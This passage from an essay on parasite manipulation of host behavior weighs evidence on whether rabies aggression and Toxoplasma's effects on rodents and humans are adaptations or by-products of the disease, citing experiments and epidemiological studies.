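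The paralytic form does not rule out manipulation. Selection favors a virus according to how many new infections it causes on average, so an effect can spread even if it fails in a third of hosts. But for selection to have shaped aggression, some viruses must have been better than others at causing it. Lian, Hueffer and Weltzin (2022), in *Interactions between the rabies virus and nicotinic acetylcholine receptors*, report that whether a patient develops the furious or the paralytic form does not seem to depend on the sequence of the glycoprotein, the protein that coats the virus. The form could still depend on another viral gene, or on differences between hosts or bites.

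### A viral protein that resembles snake toxin

The glycoprotein is nevertheless the best lead biologists have on how rabies might change behavior. It attaches to several molecules on cell surfaces, including nicotinic receptors. These receptors respond to acetylcholine, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells and from nerves to muscles. Some snake toxins block nicotinic receptors, and a stretch of the glycoprotein about 29 amino acids long resembles part of those toxins, a similarity biologists call molecular mimicry.

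In *Rabies virus modifies host behaviour through a snake-toxin like region*, Hueffer, Khatri and colleagues (2017) tested whether the glycoprotein can also block receptors found in the brain. They made frog eggs produce one of the most common kinds, the alpha4-beta2 receptor, and measured the electric current that flowed when they added acetylcholine. The full ectodomain, the part of the glycoprotein that projects from the virus, inhibited the receptor at 840 nanomolar. Four minutes later, the response to acetylcholine was still about 40 percent below its starting level. The toxin-like stretch alone also inhibited the receptor, but only at concentrations hundreds of times higher.

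The team then injected this fragment into roundworms and mice. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* feeds by pumping its throat, and acetylcholine triggers the pumping through a nicotinic receptor. Pumping stopped in six of seven injected worms and became irregular in the seventh. In mice, the team injected the fragment into a fluid-filled space in the brain, bringing its concentration in the fluid to roughly 250 micromolar. These mice crossed an unfamiliar enclosure more often than mice that received saline or a fragment with the same amino acids in scrambled order. A fragment with one altered amino acid neither inhibited the receptor nor made mice more active, which supports the idea that the original fragment affects mice by blocking nicotinic receptors.

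But none of these mice had rabies. They received an isolated piece of a viral protein, and it is uncertain whether anything comparable happens in an infected brain. Hueffer and colleagues argue that the dose was realistic, because a virus particle carries about 1,200 copies of the glycoprotein and the gap between two nerve cells is tiny. They estimate that one particle in that gap would bring the concentration to about 2.5 millimolar, ten times what the mice received. However, this estimate treats the glycoproteins as dissolved in the gap, when most would be fixed to the particle's surface.

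Hyperactivity is one sign of rabies, but the experiment did not test whether the fragment makes mice attack or bite, or whether becoming hyperactive would help the virus reach another animal.

Even if the glycoprotein does cause aggression, selection may have favored the toxin-like stretch for another reason. The virus uses nicotinic receptors when it infects muscle, so the stretch could have spread because it helps the virus get into the body. Its effect on the brain would then be a by-product. This also complicates the kind of experiment that Hoover and colleagues ran on the gypsy moth virus. If researchers altered the stretch in a live virus and the infected animals became calmer, it might only be because the virus infected them less well.

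Lian and colleagues think another nicotinic receptor in the brain, alpha7, may have more to do with aggression. Blocking it makes mice more aggressive, and people missing a piece of chromosome 15 that includes its gene also tend to be more aggressive. They propose that the virus causes aggression by blocking nicotinic receptors, but acknowledge that this lacks strong experimental support. Low activity of serotonin, a different signaling chemical, is another possible cause. In infected skunks, the virus builds up in a part of the brainstem that supplies serotonin.

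O'Brien, Thao and colleagues (2024) showed in *The human alpha7 nicotinic acetylcholine receptor is a host target* that the glycoprotein can block alpha7. The toxin-like fragment halved the receptor's response at 25 micromolar and almost abolished it at 300, while the full ectodomain halved it at 295 nanomolar. Other nicotinic receptors were much less sensitive to the fragment, and where the effect could be measured, it took 240 micromolar or more to halve their response. Replacing any one of three amino acids that the virus shares with snake toxins made the fragment weaker, but replacing a fourth made no significant difference. The experiments used frog eggs, apart from a binding test in cultured cells. The results make the proposed mechanism more plausible, but researchers still have to show that blocking alpha7 makes rabid animals bite.

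### A verdict for each symptom

Aggression in dogs and other carnivores is the strongest candidate for manipulation by the rabies virus. It fits how the virus spreads, since the virus is in the saliva when the animal is most likely to attack, and a bite puts that saliva into another animal's flesh.

Hampson and colleagues measured how much biting matters by tracing rabies from animal to animal in two districts of Tanzania between 2002 and 2006. A rabid dog bit 2.15 other dogs on average, and 49 percent of bitten dogs developed rabies if they had no vaccination and their owners did not kill them first. Multiplying these figures gives

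2.15 × 0.49 ≈ 1.05

new cases for each rabid dog. Other methods gave estimates of up to 1.3. An infection dies out if each case causes fewer than one new case on average, so even at the highest estimate the virus could not have persisted in these dogs if they had bitten a quarter fewer others.

This shows that the virus depends on biting, but not how much of the biting comes from aggression the virus causes. Healthy dogs bite too, although few would bite two other dogs in four days. The average also combines dogs with the furious and paralytic forms of rabies. To measure how much aggression benefits the virus, researchers would have to compare how many new cases each form causes.

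The case for manipulation is weaker on Poulin's other criteria. Dogs already bite, and rabies simply makes them bite more. Rabies makes many kinds of mammal aggressive, but these cases are not independent origins if the same virus causes the aggression each time.

Rabies does not make every infected animal aggressive. Cárdenas-Canales, Stockmaier and colleagues (2022), in *Social effects of rabies infection in male vampire bats*, injected 40 vampire bats with rabies virus and filmed them at night. The 15 that became rabid were no more aggressive than the others, and they groomed other bats less, even though grooming might also spread the virus. The injected strain came from coyotes, which may explain the lack of aggression. Six earlier studies that injected vampire bats did not report aggression either, while all three reports on naturally infected bats described actual or suspected aggression.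 Strains of the virus may therefore differ in how aggressive they make a bat, and selection would need such differences to act on. The virus may also gain less from making vampire bats aggressive, since they already fight often and bite other animals for food.

The aggression of rabid carnivores is probably manipulation, but nobody has proved it. Host adaptation is a poor alternative explanation, because the animal is about to die and may bite its own relatives.

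Aggression in people with rabies is a different case, because people are almost always dead-end hosts and selection could hardly have favored the virus for making them aggressive. *The Burden of Rabies in Tanzania and Its Impact on Local Communities* attributes 535 of 599 investigated bites from suspected rabid animals to dogs and only four to a category that included humans. At most, human aggression is a side effect of something that evolved in other mammals.

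Drooling is harder to judge. The virus has to be in the saliva, but more saliva may not help it spread. The extra saliva might carry more virus into a wound, or it might just drip onto the ground. Rabid animals also drool because a paralyzed throat or a hanging jaw keeps them from swallowing properly. To show that drooling helps the virus, researchers would have to find that bites from drooling animals cause more infections than bites from non-drooling animals with the same concentration of virus in their saliva. Without such evidence, it is better to assume that drooling in carnivores is a by-product of the disease. In people, drooling has almost no chance of spreading the virus.

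On present evidence, hydrophobia is a by-product of rabies. Although the word means "fear of water", the underlying problem is painful spasms of the throat and chest muscles when the patient tries to drink. These spasms, which can suffocate the patient, look more like the result of overactive reflexes that normally protect the airway than a way to keep infected saliva in the mouth. In some patients a draft of air sets off similar spasms, which would not help retain saliva. Hydrophobia is also mainly a symptom of human rabies, and rabid dogs do not usually show it even when they have trouble swallowing.

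Paralysis is also best explained as a by-product. A dog that can barely walk or close its jaw is unlikely to bite anything, although people can still catch rabies by putting their hands in its mouth. If Shuangshoti and colleagues are right about the brainstem, the paralytic form may result partly from the dog's own immune response, which slows the virus but doesn't save the dog.

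## How specific manipulation is: Toxoplasma and rodents' fear of cats

Rabies disturbs much of an animal's behavior at once, which is partly why its symptoms are hard to interpret. *Toxoplasma gondii* became famous because its effect seemed much more specific. Biologists reported that infected rats lose their fear of cats, the parasite's definitive hosts, but stay healthy and otherwise behave normally.

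The specificity of a behavioral change is how narrowly it is limited to the stimulus or action that matters for transmission. Brain damage or general illness would usually change many behaviors, mostly in ways useless to the parasite. If infected rats fear cats less but still fear other dangers, learn mazes and compete for mates, selection on the parasite for reaching cats is a better explanation than illness. If they are bolder in general, damage could explain the change just as well.

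This reasoning has limits. *Behavioral changes induced by Toxoplasma infection of rodents are highly specific* (Vyas, Kim and colleagues, 2007) mentions that destroying one small area of a rat's brain alters its defenses against predators but not its response to electric shocks. So damage in the right place can have a narrow effect. A broad effect can also be an adaptation if it gets enough hosts eaten by cats.

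### Four smells in an outdoor pen

The first tests of specificity took place in large outdoor enclosures at Oxford. Berdoy, Webster and Macdonald (1995), in *Parasite-altered behaviour*, watched 36 crosses between wild and laboratory rats compete for food and mates. Infection did not affect a rat's social rank or mating success, both of which illness would probably reduce. Infected rats explored unfamiliar things more, which is a wider effect than a loss of fear of cats, although a curious rat may be easier for a cat to catch.

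The same three biologists then tested rats' response to cats in *Fatal attraction in rats infected with Toxoplasma gondii* (2000). They used cat urine because letting cats hunt the rats would have been unethical. Laboratory rats avoid the smell even after hundreds of generations without contact with cats. Webster (2025) describes the setup in *Who makes the decisions?*. Each pen was two meters square, with a nest box in every corner. One box smelled of the rat's own bedding, one of cat urine and one of rabbit urine, and the fourth held fresh woodchips and water. The team moved the smells around between tests, filmed the rats for ten hours a night and scored 670 hours of video without knowing which rats had the parasite.

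Uninfected rats strongly avoided the cat corner. Infected rats did not, and some were drawn to it. The two groups responded alike to rabbit urine, so infected rats were not simply attracted to any strong animal smell. But rats have no reason to fear rabbits, so a fair test of specificity needs another predator.

Webster cites later experiments in which infection did not change how rodents responded to the smell of dogs or mink. Webster also cites a study of fox odor, but the odor used there did not trigger rats' specific defenses in the first place, so there was little aversion for an infection to remove.

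### The fears that stayed

The brain areas that handle fear of predators overlap with those for anxiety and learned fear, so Vyas and colleagues asked whether infected rodents also lose other fears. They infected male rats and female mice and began testing them about a month later, when the animals showed no obvious sickness.

In the main test, a rat spent an hour in a round arena with bobcat urine on one side and rabbit urine on the other. The researchers divided the time it spent in the bobcat quadrant by its total time in the bobcat and rabbit quadrants. An indifferent animal would score 0.5, and a lower score means avoidance. They calculated similar scores for objects that had been in contact with a cat:

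| Test | Uninfected | Infected |
|---|---|---|
| Rats: bobcat or rabbit urine | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Mice: bobcat or rabbit urine | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Mice: collar worn by a cat or unworn collar | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Rats: towel and collar from a cat or clean ones | 0.06 | 0.08 |

Infected rodents kept their other fears. Infected rats avoided the exposed center of an open arena as much as uninfected rats did, and they learned just as well to freeze at a tone that came before a shock. They also learned the location of a hidden platform in a water maze. Infected mice were still wary of food with an unfamiliar smell, which shows that they could smell it.

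These are good reasons to doubt that the rats were just ill. But the last row of the table fits the manipulation hypothesis less well. Infected rats avoided a cat's towel and collar almost completely, just like uninfected rats. The test had only five rats in each group, and Vyas and colleagues suggest that the towel and collar were stronger stimuli than urine. Still, a rat that investigates old urine but flees from the smell of a cat's fur may not be much easier to catch.

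The researchers also looked for parasite cysts in the brain. *Toxoplasma* multiplies quickly at first and then forms slow-growing cysts, which can last for the rest of the host's life. The cysts were about twice as dense in the amygdala, an area important for fear, as in the other areas examined. The evidence for this pattern is weak, though, because the researchers found no significant difference when they compared all nine brain areas, and found one only after combining the areas into three groups.

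### Mice that had cleared the parasite

If cysts in the amygdala cause the loss of fear, the fear should return when the cysts are gone. Ingram, Goodrich and colleagues (2013) were able to check this in *Mice Infected with Low-Virulence Strains of Toxoplasma gondii Lose Their Innate Aversion*. Most earlier mouse studies used strains from the Type II lineage, which can make mice quite sick. Ingram and colleagues used a mild Type III strain and a Type I strain they describe as attenuated, because it lacked the genes that normally make Type I deadly to mice.

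The experiment had two infected groups and one uninfected group, each with ten male mice. Each mouse spent an hour in the dark in a cage with a dish of bobcat or rabbit urine at one end, while infrared beams recorded where it went. Uninfected mice avoided the bobcat urine. None of the infected mice did, whether tested three weeks, two months or four months after infection. The infected mice could still smell normally, judging by how quickly they found a buried cookie.

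After the last test, the brains of all the mice with the Type III strain still contained the parasite and many immune cells. The researchers could not detect any parasite DNA in the brains of the Type I group, which had no more immune cells than those of uninfected mice. Antibodies in the blood confirmed that the Type I mice had been infected. In a separate experiment, the Type I strain appeared in some mouse brains between 5 and 20 days after infection and then became undetectable.

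Ingram and colleagues conclude that the parasite may permanently change the brain during the first three weeks of infection. They tested only a tenth of each brain's tissue for parasite DNA, so they could have missed a few cysts, but a few cysts would hardly explain why every mouse lost its aversion. The result is a problem for any explanation that requires persistent cysts or inflammation. The experiment provides little evidence about specificity, because the only predator smell it used was a cat's.

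### A general loss of caution

The strongest evidence against a specific effect comes from mice that met other predators. In *Neuroinflammation-Associated Aspecific Manipulation of Mouse Predator Fear by Toxoplasma gondii*, Boillat, Hammoudi and colleagues (2020) infected male mice with a Type II strain and gave them a long series of tests. On a raised, cross-shaped platform, infected mice spent more time on the two arms without walls, a standard sign of low anxiety. They also explored more and no longer preferred the company of another mouse to an object. When an experimenter put a gloved hand in the cage, uninfected mice tended to bury it or rattle their tails, while infected mice walked up and touched it.

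Infected mice were attracted to bobcat urine when it was the only smell, as in the earlier studies. The researchers then gave mice a choice of four compartments, which smelled of bobcat, fox, guinea pig or the mouse's own bedding. Infected mice left their own bedding more readily, but they spent the extra time with the fox and guinea pig smells and showed no special interest in the bobcat smell.

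This test can't show much about a specific loss of fear, because uninfected mice investigated the bobcat, fox and guinea pig smells almost equally. Boillat and colleagues acknowledge that mice quickly get used to predator smells in a laboratory, so they also used a live predator, an anesthetized rat placed in the open part of a two-chamber arena. Uninfected mice stayed in the hiding place, while infected mice spent more time near the rat. The infected mice did lose fear, but of a predator in which *Toxoplasma* cannot reproduce sexually.

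The changes were greatest in the mice with the most cysts and the strongest signs of inflammation. Mice infected with mutant strains that formed few cysts behaved much more like uninfected ones. About 11 percent of the genes the team detected in the brain changed in activity at least twofold, and many of those that became more active were immune genes. The cysts were scattered differently in each brain and were not concentrated in the areas that control fear of predators.

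Boillat and colleagues think that inflammation changes behavior broadly. But mice with more cysts also have more inflammation, so the correlations can't separate the effects of the two. Inflammation also has trouble explaining Ingram's results, because mice infected with a Type I strain showed no lasting inflammation and still did not avoid cat urine. An early burst of inflammation could have done permanent damage, but nobody has shown that it did.

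### Rats or mice

Tong, Pavey and colleagues (2021), in *Behavioral biology of Toxoplasma gondii infection*, attribute much of the disagreement to the animals and parasite strains that different laboratories use. They say that rats with a mild infection hardly get sick and show narrow changes in behavior, while inbred mice with a virulent strain get very sick and show broad changes. Not all results fit this division. Boillat and colleagues found broad changes with a Type II strain, which Tong and colleagues count among the less virulent, and Vyas and colleagues found narrow changes in inbred mice.

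For a similar reason, Webster considers rats a better model than mice. Infected mice can be so ill that the illness hides any subtler effect. The evidence for specificity is also strongest in rats, although its quality varies. In *Toxoplasma gondii induced cognitive impairment in rats via dysregulation of dopamine receptors*, infected rats spent more time near cat urine than dog urine, while rats given a drug that impairs thinking were drawn to both. But each group had only six rats, and the infected rats' times near the two smells overlapped widely.

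Another experiment looked for signs of lasting inflammation in rats. In *Gut microbiota composition does not associate with Toxoplasma infection in rats*, Taggart, Liddicoat and colleagues reasoned that inflammation strong enough to change behavior should also disturb gut bacteria. They found no link between infection and those bacteria. This evidence is indirect, because this method does not measure inflammation in the brain.

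Results from mice still matter, even though rats may give a cleaner experiment, because cats eat mice too. If infection makes wild mice generally reckless, selection on the parasite can act on that effect as well. It is unclear whether wild mice respond as laboratory mice do. Worth, Thompson and Lymbery (2014), in *Reevaluating the evidence for Toxoplasma gondii-induced behavioural changes in rodents*, call for experiments on how parasite strain, host species and sex combine to alter behavior.

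### Dopamine made by the parasite

A specific effect would be easier to believe if biologists could trace it to a parasite gene, as Hoover and colleagues did for climbing in gypsy moth caterpillars. The leading candidate involves dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use in motivation and reward. In mammals, the enzyme tyrosine hydroxylase turns the amino acid tyrosine into L-DOPA, and a second enzyme turns L-DOPA into dopamine. *Toxoplasma* has two genes for an enzyme that performs the first step. One is always active, and the other, *AaaH2*, becomes more active in the slow-growing stage that forms cysts.

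Webster describes the findings that made this idea attractive. In 1985, a biologist measured 14 percent more dopamine in the brains of chronically infected mice than in uninfected ones. In later work, infected dopamine-producing cells released 350 percent more dopamine than uninfected cells. Haloperidol, an antipsychotic drug that blocks a dopamine receptor, prevented infected rats from becoming attracted to cat urine. But the drug also stops the parasite from multiplying in cell cultures, so it may have worked by treating the infection.

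Later experiments on mice counted against the idea. In one, neither deleting *AaaH2* nor making it overactive changed the amount of dopamine in the brain. In two others, infected mice behaved just as abnormally when the parasite lacked the gene.

In *The role of parasite-produced dopamine in Toxoplasma gondii-altered host behaviour*, Calvo-Urbano, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) object that the deletions left the second gene intact, so the parasite could still make the enzyme. They also think the tests were unsuitable. In one of the mouse studies, tests lasted 6 to 10 minutes, but earlier work on rats suggested that it takes at least two and a half hours to measure the attraction to cat urine reliably.

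Their own experiment went the other way and gave rats parasites that made extra enzyme. It used 85 rats of both sexes in five groups:

- 24 rats had no infection.
- 23 had the natural, wild-type parasite.
- 12 had an engineered parasite with a normal level of the enzyme, to control for the effects of engineering.
- 11 had an engineered parasite with a moderately raised level.
- 15 had an engineered parasite with a high level.

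Six weeks after infection, each rat spent two and a half hours in a smaller indoor version of the pen with four smells, while software tracked its movements. Uninfected rats spent the smallest share of their time in the cat corner. Among rats with engineered parasites, the share rose with the enzyme level. Infected rats stayed in the cat corner longer and tended to move more slowly there, but they did not enter it more often.

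The trend supports a role for the enzyme, but not firmly. The high-enzyme group clearly differed from both other engineered groups, but the moderate group did not clearly differ from the one with normal enzyme levels. One rat in the normal-enzyme group spent more than 95 percent of its time in the cat corner. Calvo-Urbano and colleagues left it out of the main analysis. Including it raised the group's average substantially, which weakens the trend.

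The wild-type parasite had the largest effect, even though it made less of the enzyme than the two lines with extra copies of the gene. Calvo-Urbano and colleagues suggest that genetic engineering weakened all three engineered lines. That is plausible, but it also means that something other than the enzyme strongly affected behavior. The team tested only one engineered line at each enzyme level, and those lines might differ in other ways. They also did not measure dopamine in the rats' brains.

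If cysts have to keep supplying dopamine, it is also hard to see why Ingram's mice still showed no aversion months after the parasite had become undetectable. Even if the enzyme does make rats linger near cat urine, selection may have favored its genes for another reason. Calvo-Urbano and colleagues cite evidence that the genes help the parasite develop inside the cat's intestine.

Other mechanisms may also contribute. Tong and colleagues describe experiments in which infection raised testosterone in male rats and castration prevented the change in behavior. This does not explain the effect in females. House, Vyas and Sapolsky (2011), in *Predator Cat Odors Activate Sexual Arousal Pathways in Brains*, found that the smell of cats activated brain pathways involved in sexual arousal in infected male rats. This might explain why some infected rats approach the smell instead of ignoring it.

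### Whether cats catch more infected rodents

None of these experiments measured how many rodents cats ate. In *Adaptive host manipulation by Toxoplasma gondii*, Worth, Lymbery and Thompson (2013) found no convincing evidence that the changes in behavior help the parasite reach cats. In 2021, Tong and colleagues still listed as unknown whether cats eat infected rodents at a higher rate than uninfected ones.

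Risky-looking behavior is a poor substitute for that measurement. Zimmer (2013), in *The Great Puppet-Master Debate*, describes a tapeworm that must get from beetles into rats. Infected beetles spend more time in the open, but this did not make them more likely to be eaten. Webster, who ran that experiment, still thinks the case for manipulation by *Toxoplasma* is strong. Michael Eisen, who worked on the mouse study with Ingram, told Zimmer that a proper test with cats would be almost impossible, partly because the result might depend on where researchers released the mice.

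Worth and colleagues also question how much *Toxoplasma* needs cats. The parasite can reproduce asexually and pass from an infected animal to almost any mammal or bird that eats it, or from a mother to her young. In one of the Oxford enclosures, Webster found that about 35 percent of the rats had been infected, the same as in wild rats nearby, although the colony had gone around three years without direct contact with cats. Webster thinks that mothers probably passed the parasite to their young. If most *Toxoplasma* lineages can go for long periods without entering a cat, selection for traits that help them get into one may be weak.

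Eisen replies that the parasite would hardly have kept so many genes for sexual reproduction if cats did not matter. Vyas (2015), in *Mechanisms of Host Behavioral Change in Toxoplasma gondii Rodent Association*, adds that sex mixes the parasite's genes, and that cats release infectious, egg-like oocysts in their feces, which can reach grazing animals that never eat meat. These are good reasons to think that selection favors getting into cats, but they don't show that selection produced the change in rodents. Another single-celled parasite, *Eimeria vermiformis*, also makes mice less afraid of cats, but it spreads directly from mouse to mouse and gains nothing when a cat eats its host. Reduced fear of cats can therefore be a by-product.

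Manipulation could even reduce how often *Toxoplasma* passes from mother to young. Lelu points out that this route requires a host that stays alive and breeds, so a parasite that gets its host killed sooner has fewer chances to use it.

### When general boldness pays

If infection makes rodents bolder toward every predator, foxes and owls will eat many of the infected ones, and *Toxoplasma* cannot reproduce sexually in those animals. Whether selection could still favor this boldness depends on what else kills rodents.

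Let *c* be the rate at which cats kill them, *o* the rate for other predators and *m* the rate for everything else, such as cold, hunger and disease. The share of hosts that end up in a cat is

*c* / (*c* + *o* + *m*)

In an invented example, hosts die at rates of 1 from cats, 3 from other predators and 16 from other causes, so cats kill 1 host in 20, or 5 percent. If a parasite doubles the risk from all predators, the rates become 2, 6 and 16, and cats kill 2 in 24, or 8.3 percent. If it doubles the risk from cats alone, cats kill 2 in 21, or 9.5 percent.

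The crude parasite does nearly as well as the precise one. It loses more hosts to foxes and owls, but most hosts would have died without passing it to a cat anyway. The crude parasite gets into cats 67 percent more often than one that has no effect on behavior. Restricting the effect to cats adds only another 14 percent. That would still be enough for selection to favor a more precise variant if one arose, but a crude effect could spread first and last a long time.

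Without other causes of death, the result is quite different:

| Effect of the parasite | With other causes of death | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 25% |
| Doubles the risk from all predators | 8.3% | 25% |
| Doubles the risk from cats only | 9.5% | 40% |

If predators kill every host anyway, general boldness gets hosts eaten sooner but doesn't increase the share eaten by cats, so only an effect specific to cats helps the parasite. Boillat and colleagues make the same general point, noting that nonspecific manipulation can be adaptive, depending on the host's initial risk of predation.

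The calculation treats a host eaten by a fox as a complete loss. This overstates how much crude boldness harms *Toxoplasma*, because the parasite can infect the fox and go on living there. On the other hand, the calculation ignores the young that a host might have infected if it had lived longer.

*Non-Specific Manipulation of Gammarid Behaviour by P. minutus Parasite Enhances Their Predation* reports that infection with a thorny-headed worm changed the behavior of small freshwater crustaceans in a nonspecific way, yet still made the birds that are the worm's definitive hosts eat more of them. So the broad changes that Boillat and colleagues found in mice do not refute manipulation by *Toxoplasma*, but they do remove the best argument for it, at least in those mice, because damage from inflammation would cause much the same changes. To settle the matter, researchers would need to know how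 much infection raises a rodent's risk of being eaten by a cat, and how many rodents die of other causes first.

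## Effects on hosts that do not matter to the parasite: Toxoplasma in humans

About a third of the world's people carry *Toxoplasma*. They catch it by eating undercooked meat or by swallowing traces of cat feces in soil, water or food. Most never feel ill, and the parasite stays in their brains and muscles for life. Some researchers think it also changes how people behave, with effects ranging from slower reactions to schizophrenia. Cats hardly ever eat people, so these effects would hardly help the parasite spread. A woman who catches it during pregnancy can pass it to her child, but it normally spreads no further from the child.

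Selection could still explain an effect in people if it favored the same effect in another host. In *Beyond Latency*, a review of thirty years of research, Latifi and Flegr (2025) argue that the parasite probably cannot distinguish between its intermediate hosts. If it releases a substance that makes rats less afraid of cats, it may release the same substance in people, whose brain chemistry is similar. The result in people would be a spill-over effect that doesn't benefit the parasite.

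Selection on the parasite would not remove a spill-over effect in people either, because people are dead-end hosts. The harm could last as long as the mechanism benefited the parasite in rodents.

It is still uncertain whether selection favored the loss of fear in infected rodents. If it results only from brain inflammation, then both it and any similar change in people would be by-products. According to Yong (2016), in *Does a Brain Parasite Make Chimps Morbidly Attracted to Leopards?*, inflammation is also the likely reason that infected sea otters are more vulnerable to sharks. The parasite cannot reproduce sexually in a shark.

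### Chimpanzees and leopard urine

Another proposal is that the effects in people are left over from a time when big cats hunted our ancestors and selection favored manipulation of primates themselves. Leopards still eat chimpanzees, which are close relatives of ours. In *Morbid attraction to leopard urine in Toxoplasma-infected chimpanzees*, Poirotte, Kappeler and colleagues (2016) put leopard urine on the enclosure fences of 33 captive chimpanzees in Gabon, 9 of them infected. The infected chimpanzees approached and investigated it more often than the others did. The two groups did not differ in their response to urine from people, lions or tigers.

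The researchers acknowledged that reckless chimpanzees might be more likely both to catch the parasite and to investigate a leopard's smell. Eisen, Ingram's colleague on the mouse study, told The New York Times (2016) that the result was "interesting but nowhere near convincing". Poirotte agreed that testing the same animals before and after infection could help, but this would be very hard to do.

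General recklessness would not explain why only leopard urine had an effect on the infected chimpanzees. But Yong points out that infected rodents respond differently from uninfected ones to the urine of all sorts of cats, including tigers. If the chimpanzee result were manipulation, the parasite would need a different effect in each host, matched to that host's predator. It is easier to believe that the result, which came from only nine infected animals, was due to chance.

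Flegr, Lenochová and colleagues (2011), in *Fatal Attraction Phenomenon in Humans*, asked 34 infected and 134 uninfected students to rate the smell of urine from a cat, horse, tiger, hyena and dog, without telling them which was which. Infected men found cat urine more pleasant than uninfected men did, but infected women found it less pleasant than uninfected women. We would not expect opposite effects in men and women if the change were a spill-over from the manipulation of rodents or a leftover from the manipulation of our ancestors.

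### Why infected people might differ anyway

Researchers cannot infect people at random, so they test blood for antibodies, which show past infection, and compare people who have the antibodies with people who don't. They often report an odds ratio, which is the odds of an outcome among infected people divided by the odds among uninfected people. The odds in each group are the number of people with the outcome divided by the number without it. A ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups.

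Something other than the parasite may produce a ratio above 1 by affecting both infection and the outcome, which is called confounding. Sugden, Moffitt and colleagues (2016), in *Is Toxoplasma Gondii Infection Related to Brain and Behavior Impairments in Humans?*, studied people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973, whom researchers had followed since early childhood. At age 38, 236 of the 837 people tested had antibodies. About 30 percent of the infected people had a criminal conviction, compared with 23 percent of the others, an odds ratio of 1.44. But men were more likely than women to be infected, and men also commit more crimes. Adjusting for sex and for time spent in New Zealand lowered the ratio to 1.19, which could easily be due to chance.

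Other confounders are harder to remove. *Health Outcomes Associated with Asymptomatic Toxoplasma gondii Seropositivity in Young Adults* (Israel, Merzon and colleagues, 2026) compared 19,443 infected Israelis, nearly all of them women, with the same number of uninfected people, matched for age, sex, ethnic sector, pregnancy history and the wealth of their area. Over an average of almost 13 years, the infected group had more car accidents and suicide attempts, but also more hepatitis C, syphilis and Caesarean births.

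Israel and colleagues suggest that the parasite may alter people's immune systems or make them take more risks. It seems at least as likely that the two groups lived differently in ways the matching missed. The researchers chose not to match on smoking or drinking because infection might cause those habits. They argue that people usually catch the parasite in childhood or adolescence, before such habits could affect their risk of infection. But a difficult childhood could make both infection and later smoking more likely.

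The outcome can also lead to infection, which is called reverse causation. A person with a serious mental illness might take less care over food and catch the parasite as a result.

Testing many outcomes also makes false positives more likely. Sugden and colleagues tested 27. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, chance alone would produce 27 × 0.05, or about 1.4, positive results on average. They found one, on a test of memory for words. Flegr and Horáček (2020), in *Negative Effects of Latent Toxoplasmosis on Mental Health*, looked for links between infection and 24 disorders among 6,367 people who answered an internet survey. The odds ratio for autism was 4.78, higher than the 3.33 for schizophrenia. Autism begins in early childhood, so an infection caught later cannot cause it. The high ratio may be due more to who took the survey than to the parasite.

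### Personality and reaction times

Research on Toxoplasma and human behavior began in the 1990s, when Jaroslav Flegr's group in Prague gave people personality questionnaires. Compared with uninfected people of the same sex, infected men scored lower on respect for rules and higher on suspicion, while infected women were warmer and less suspicious. One evolutionary explanation was that unpleasant men would end up alone, where predators could catch them, while sociable women would attract partners and pass the parasite to their children. Latifi and Flegr doubt this, because the parasite evolved mainly in other animals, where such traits would hardly help it.

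The results also depend on the questionnaire. On a different questionnaire, infected people scored lower on novelty seeking, including impulsiveness, the opposite of what we would expect if the parasite made people reckless. In Dunedin, Sugden and colleagues asked people who knew the participants well to rate them on five broad traits. Infected and uninfected people differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation on every trait. The parasite probably has no consistent effect on personality.

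The evidence on reaction times is somewhat better. In an early test by Flegr's group, infected people reacted more slowly in the second and third minutes but not the first, as if they tired sooner. Latifi and Flegr also cite a meta-analysis that pooled 13 studies with 13,289 participants and linked infection to slower mental processing. The Dunedin participants showed no such difference. Reaction times averaged 328 milliseconds for infected people and 330 for the others. However, a test that doesn't tire people might miss an effect that appears only with fatigue.

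It is plausible that *Toxoplasma* slightly slows people's reactions, but this may have nothing to do with manipulation. Latifi and Flegr describe a study that compared *Toxoplasma* with cytomegalovirus, a common virus that can also affect the brain. The study linked the virus to slower reactions and poorer memory in women. Cytomegalovirus spreads through close contact and does not benefit from a predator catching its host, so general brain damage could explain such effects in both infections.

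### Traffic accidents and suicide attempts

Slow reactions could make driving more dangerous. In a Czech study by Flegr's group, infected people had 2.65 times the odds of a traffic accident. *Driving us mad*, a meta-analysis of papers up to February 2019, found a weaker link between infection and accidents, and also linked infection to suicide attempts. For *Large-scale study of Toxoplasma and Cytomegalovirus* (2019), Sølvsten Burgdorf, Trabjerg and colleagues searched the health records of 81,912 Danish blood donors and analyzed blood samples from 11,546 of them.

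| Source | Traffic accidents | Suicide attempts |
|---|---|---|
| *Driving us mad* | 1.69 | 1.39 |
| Sølvsten Burgdorf and colleagues | 1.11 | 1.13 (including suicides) |
| Israel and colleagues | 1.22 | 1.82 |
| Sugden and colleagues | not reported | 2.63 |

(Israel and colleagues' figures are hazard ratios, which compare how often something happens over time, but for uncommon events they are close to odds ratios.)

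The two large studies of traffic accidents found much smaller effects than the early work. Publication bias could explain this, because a small study has to find a large effect for its result to be statistically significant, and weak results often go unpublished. The same bias could explain the shrinking effects in research on host manipulation. A comparison of 87 countries also found more disabling traffic accidents where infection was more common, but the link disappeared after the researchers accounted for wealth, roads, vehicles and general health. Infected people probably have slightly more accidents, but it is doubtful that the parasite causes the increase.

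The link with suicide attempts appears more often, but it can sound larger than it is. In Dunedin, 8 of 236 infected people (34 per thousand) and 8 of 601 uninfected people (13 per thousand) reported an attempt between the ages of 32 and 38. With only 16 cases, the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.97, essentially no effect, to 7.14.

The meta-analysis gives a more reliable ratio. To turn it into an absolute risk, take the odds among uninfected people in Dunedin, multiply them by 1.39 and convert the result back into a share of people:

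8/593 × 1.39 ≈ 0.0188, and 0.0188 / 1.0188 ≈ 0.018

So about 18 of every thousand infected people would attempt suicide over those six years, compared with 13 of every thousand uninfected people. Even if the parasite caused the whole difference, that would be five more people per thousand.

In *Toxoplasma gondii Infection and Self-directed Violence in Mothers*, Pedersen, Mortensen and colleagues followed Danish women from the birth of a child in the early 1990s until 2006. Infected mothers were more likely to harm themselves, and the risk was greater in those with higher antibody levels. Following women forward in time makes reverse causation less likely, but it does not remove confounding. Among the Danish blood donors, cytomegalovirus (odds ratio 1.31) was more strongly linked to suicidal behavior than *Toxoplasma* was. *Toxoplasma* may contribute to suicide attempts, but the evidence does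 not establish that it does.

### Risk-taking and entrepreneurship

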